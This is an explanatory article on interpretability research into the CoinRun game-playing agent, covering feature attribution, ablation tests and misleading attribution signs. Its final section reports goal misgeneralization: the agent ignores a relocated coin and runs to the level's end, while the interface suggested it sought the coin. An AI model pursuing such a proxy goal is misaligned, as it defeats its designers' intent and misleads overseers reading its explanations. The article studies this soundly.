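The interface plays a recording of the game and overlays coloured spots where each feature raised or lowered the value estimate. Each feature can keep its own colour because the features stay the same from frame to frame. A legend shows what each feature responds to.

The legend uses dataset examples because optimization produced only featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first. Changing the random shifts, penalizing extreme colours, optimizing for NMF directions and retraining the network with varied graphics made no noticeable difference. Hilton and colleagues suggest that optimization failed because the game requires little visual ability. A detector can recognize an object from a few pixels, a shortcut that works on game frames but behaves unpredictably on the much wider range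 of images that optimization explores.

Ordinary dataset examples can also miss part of what a feature does, because the same feature may detect unrelated things in different parts of the frame. The researchers made a second kind of picture that shows, for each position, the frame that activated the feature most strongly there. For the coin feature, it showed coins on the right of the frame and, in the top left, a white velocity square indicating that the agent is moving right at full speed.

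### Finding mistakes in the value estimate

Hilton and colleagues found frames worth examining by measuring how much better or worse each action turned out than the network had predicted. Unusually large differences can reveal errors in the value estimate.

In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single timestep. The interface attributed the rise to the coin feature, at a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when the grey-blue agent, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the effect came from the agent. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

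These examples show how an imperfect detector can help explain a mistake. A graph of the value estimate would show only that the estimate jumped. The interface adds a specific explanation, which someone could test by repainting the yellow-brown shape and running the frame again.

The researchers also used the interface to study individual failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. With no memory of the buzzsaw, the agent moved too far right and hit it. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often the interface can explain a failure.

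### Removing a feature from the network

To test the features more systematically, Hilton and colleagues made the agent "blind" to some of them. For a feature with direction $\mathbf v$, they used the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{\mathbf v\mathbf v^{\top}}{\|\mathbf v\|^2},$$

which removes the part of an activation vector that lies along $\mathbf v$. For example, if $\mathbf v=(1,0)$, it turns $(4,3)$ into $(0,3)$. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they could build $P$ into its weights. Since each direction was close to a single channel, this was almost the same as deleting the weights that read that channel.

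The researchers made one edit to blind the agent to buzzsaws and another to blind it to enemies moving left. For comparison with complete blindness, they also ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Cause of failure | Original | Buzzsaw edit | Left-moving enemy edit | Original, invisible buzzsaws |
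|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% | 32.20% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% | 0.05% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% | 0.05% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit raised buzzsaw failures from 37 levels to 1,276 and left other failures almost unchanged, so general damage to the network does not explain the increase. The enemy edit was less precise, because failures due to enemies moving right also rose, from 12 levels to 97. Enemies can change direction, so the agent may have hit some that turned around after it failed to avoid them. The edit may also have removed some information about enemies moving right.

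The buzzsaw feature clearly mattered, but the network had other ways to detect buzzsaws. The edit caused only 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. Because no connection bypasses layer 2b, the remaining information must have been in other directions of the same layer.

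The test also shows that the feature mattered to both the value estimate and the policy. The researchers had chosen it for its effect on the value estimate, and the failures depend on the policy. However, removing the feature from every frame doesn't test individual attribution scores, such as a 3-percentage-point drop in the value estimate attributed to one buzzsaw. It also doesn't show whether attribution found a better feature than a simpler method, such as choosing the channel most active on buzzsaws, would have.

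### Similar tests on other agents

Later studies of game-playing agents also found that a feature can influence behavior without being the only one that does. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer track the cheese. Changing a single activation in one of these channels often sent the agent to a different place. On a measure of how likely the agent was to go straight to the chosen place, changing one channel scored 0.647 and changing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways to locate it.

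In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a stronger comparison on an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. They labelled 59 channels as storing the agent's planned moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Since the groups differed in size, they also erased 37 planning channels chosen at random, which still caused a drop of 41.3%. A similar comparison with other directions in layer 2b would have strengthened the CoinRun test.

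In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers gave an agent Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the agent's activations to represent a plan to take the long route, and the agent then tended to take it. This tests what a representation means more precisely than deleting it does, because the researchers have to predict what the agent will do instead.

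### Attributions with unexpected signs

Some of the CoinRun attributions looked strangely concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of feature and position accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution, perhaps because the network recognizes objects from a few pixels. The full interface spreads each score over nearby positions so that stronger scores appear as larger spots, but this spreading makes their locations less exact.

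The signs were harder to explain. In the same frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score right beside it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was collinearity, which means that some features almost always appear together, so training doesn't determine how the network should divide the credit between them. For example, every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. These three networks would all be equally accurate during training:

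| Effect of coin and wall | Both visible | Coin only | Wall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin +1, wall +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Coin +3, wall −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Coin 0, wall +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

The first two rows are Hilton and colleagues' example. In the second network, attribution would correctly give the wall a score of −1, and the viewer's only mistake would be to conclude that walls make success less likely.

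A negative score can be necessary for an accurate prediction. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a feature that is unrelated to the answer but helps cancel noise in another feature. For example, one detector might measure a coin's colour plus the brightness of the background, while another measures only the brightness. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the coin. If the coin contributes 1 and the background 0.5, the two detectors get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, although the background's brightness is unrelated to whether a coin is present.

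*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes integrated gradients and many other methods for attributing importance to such features. This is a fault if the score is used to find which features are associated with success in the game, but the score correctly describes what the network computed.

*Greedy PIG* (2023) shows that interactions between features can also give an integrated gradient an unexpected sign. For instance, if $F=a-3ab$, switching on $a$ alone raises the output from 0 to 1. When both features are on, the integrated gradient for $a$ is

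$$\int_0^1(1-3t)\,dt=-0.5.$$

A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by measuring a feature's effect with the other features on and then with them off. The wall's effect would be the same both times in the coin and wall example, but in the interaction example the effect of $a$ changes from +1 to −2.

Unusual frames caused another problem. When the agent activated the buzzsaw feature, most of the other features also had large positive and negative scores. Much of the attribution lay outside the NMF directions, so the interface showed it separately as a "residual". Hilton and colleagues suggest this happens because NMF weights all frames equally, so rare frames have little influence on the directions. The features may therefore give the least complete description of unusual frames, which are often the ones a user most needs explained.

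### Training levels and readable features

The features were interpretable only when the network had trained on many different levels. Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels and trained two networks at each number. Two of the researchers then judged what share of each network's features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows averages for some of the networks.

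| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level takes, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The researchers proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance, which could explain why the researchers found interpretable features for objects but not for simple visual patterns.

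The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. Their ratings were subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. They could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

### The agent that ignores the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained their own agent on ordinary levels and then tested it with the coin placed elsewhere. The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Members of the team also tried Hilton and colleagues' published network, which did the same. A viewer of the interface could easily conclude that the agent was trying to reach the coin, because the interface showed a coin feature that raised the value estimate.

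In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared such an agent with a simple program that only moves and jumps to the right. When the coin was in a random place, the trained agent collected it in 59.13% of levels and the simple program in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding hazards rather than seeking the coin.

In Langosco and colleagues' network, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This resembles the network in the third row of the coin and wall table, which gives all the credit to the wall. The coin and the wall appear together in ordinary levels, so the difference between crediting one and crediting the other shows up only when someone separates them.

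Even a perfect explanation of the value estimate wouldn't show what the agent will do, because the policy doesn't use the estimate to choose actions. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this by making the wall at the end of the level passable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall.

Hilton and colleagues removed the features for buzzsaws and left-moving enemies, but not the one for coins. If the later results apply to their network, removing the coin feature would barely change where the agent goes. It might still disturb the agent's movements, because the feature also responds to the velocity square.

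The researchers who ran the coin experiment also applied the CoinRun interface to levels with randomly placed coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and several features now mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. An online commenter pointed out that the coin detector might have become less active, or the value function might have depended on it less. The modified game also lacked the velocity squares that Hilton and colleagues' network had seen in training, which could have affected the comparison.

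Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the coin's position also makes the attributions less ambiguous, because the network can no longer treat the coin and the wall as interchangeable.

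The same commenter noted that one feature, labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", often responds during play to platforms without buzzsaws, even though all its dataset examples contain them. The examples can all contain buzzsaws even if the feature depends mostly on platforms, because a buzzsaw that adds only a little to the activation is enough to put a frame among the strongest examples.
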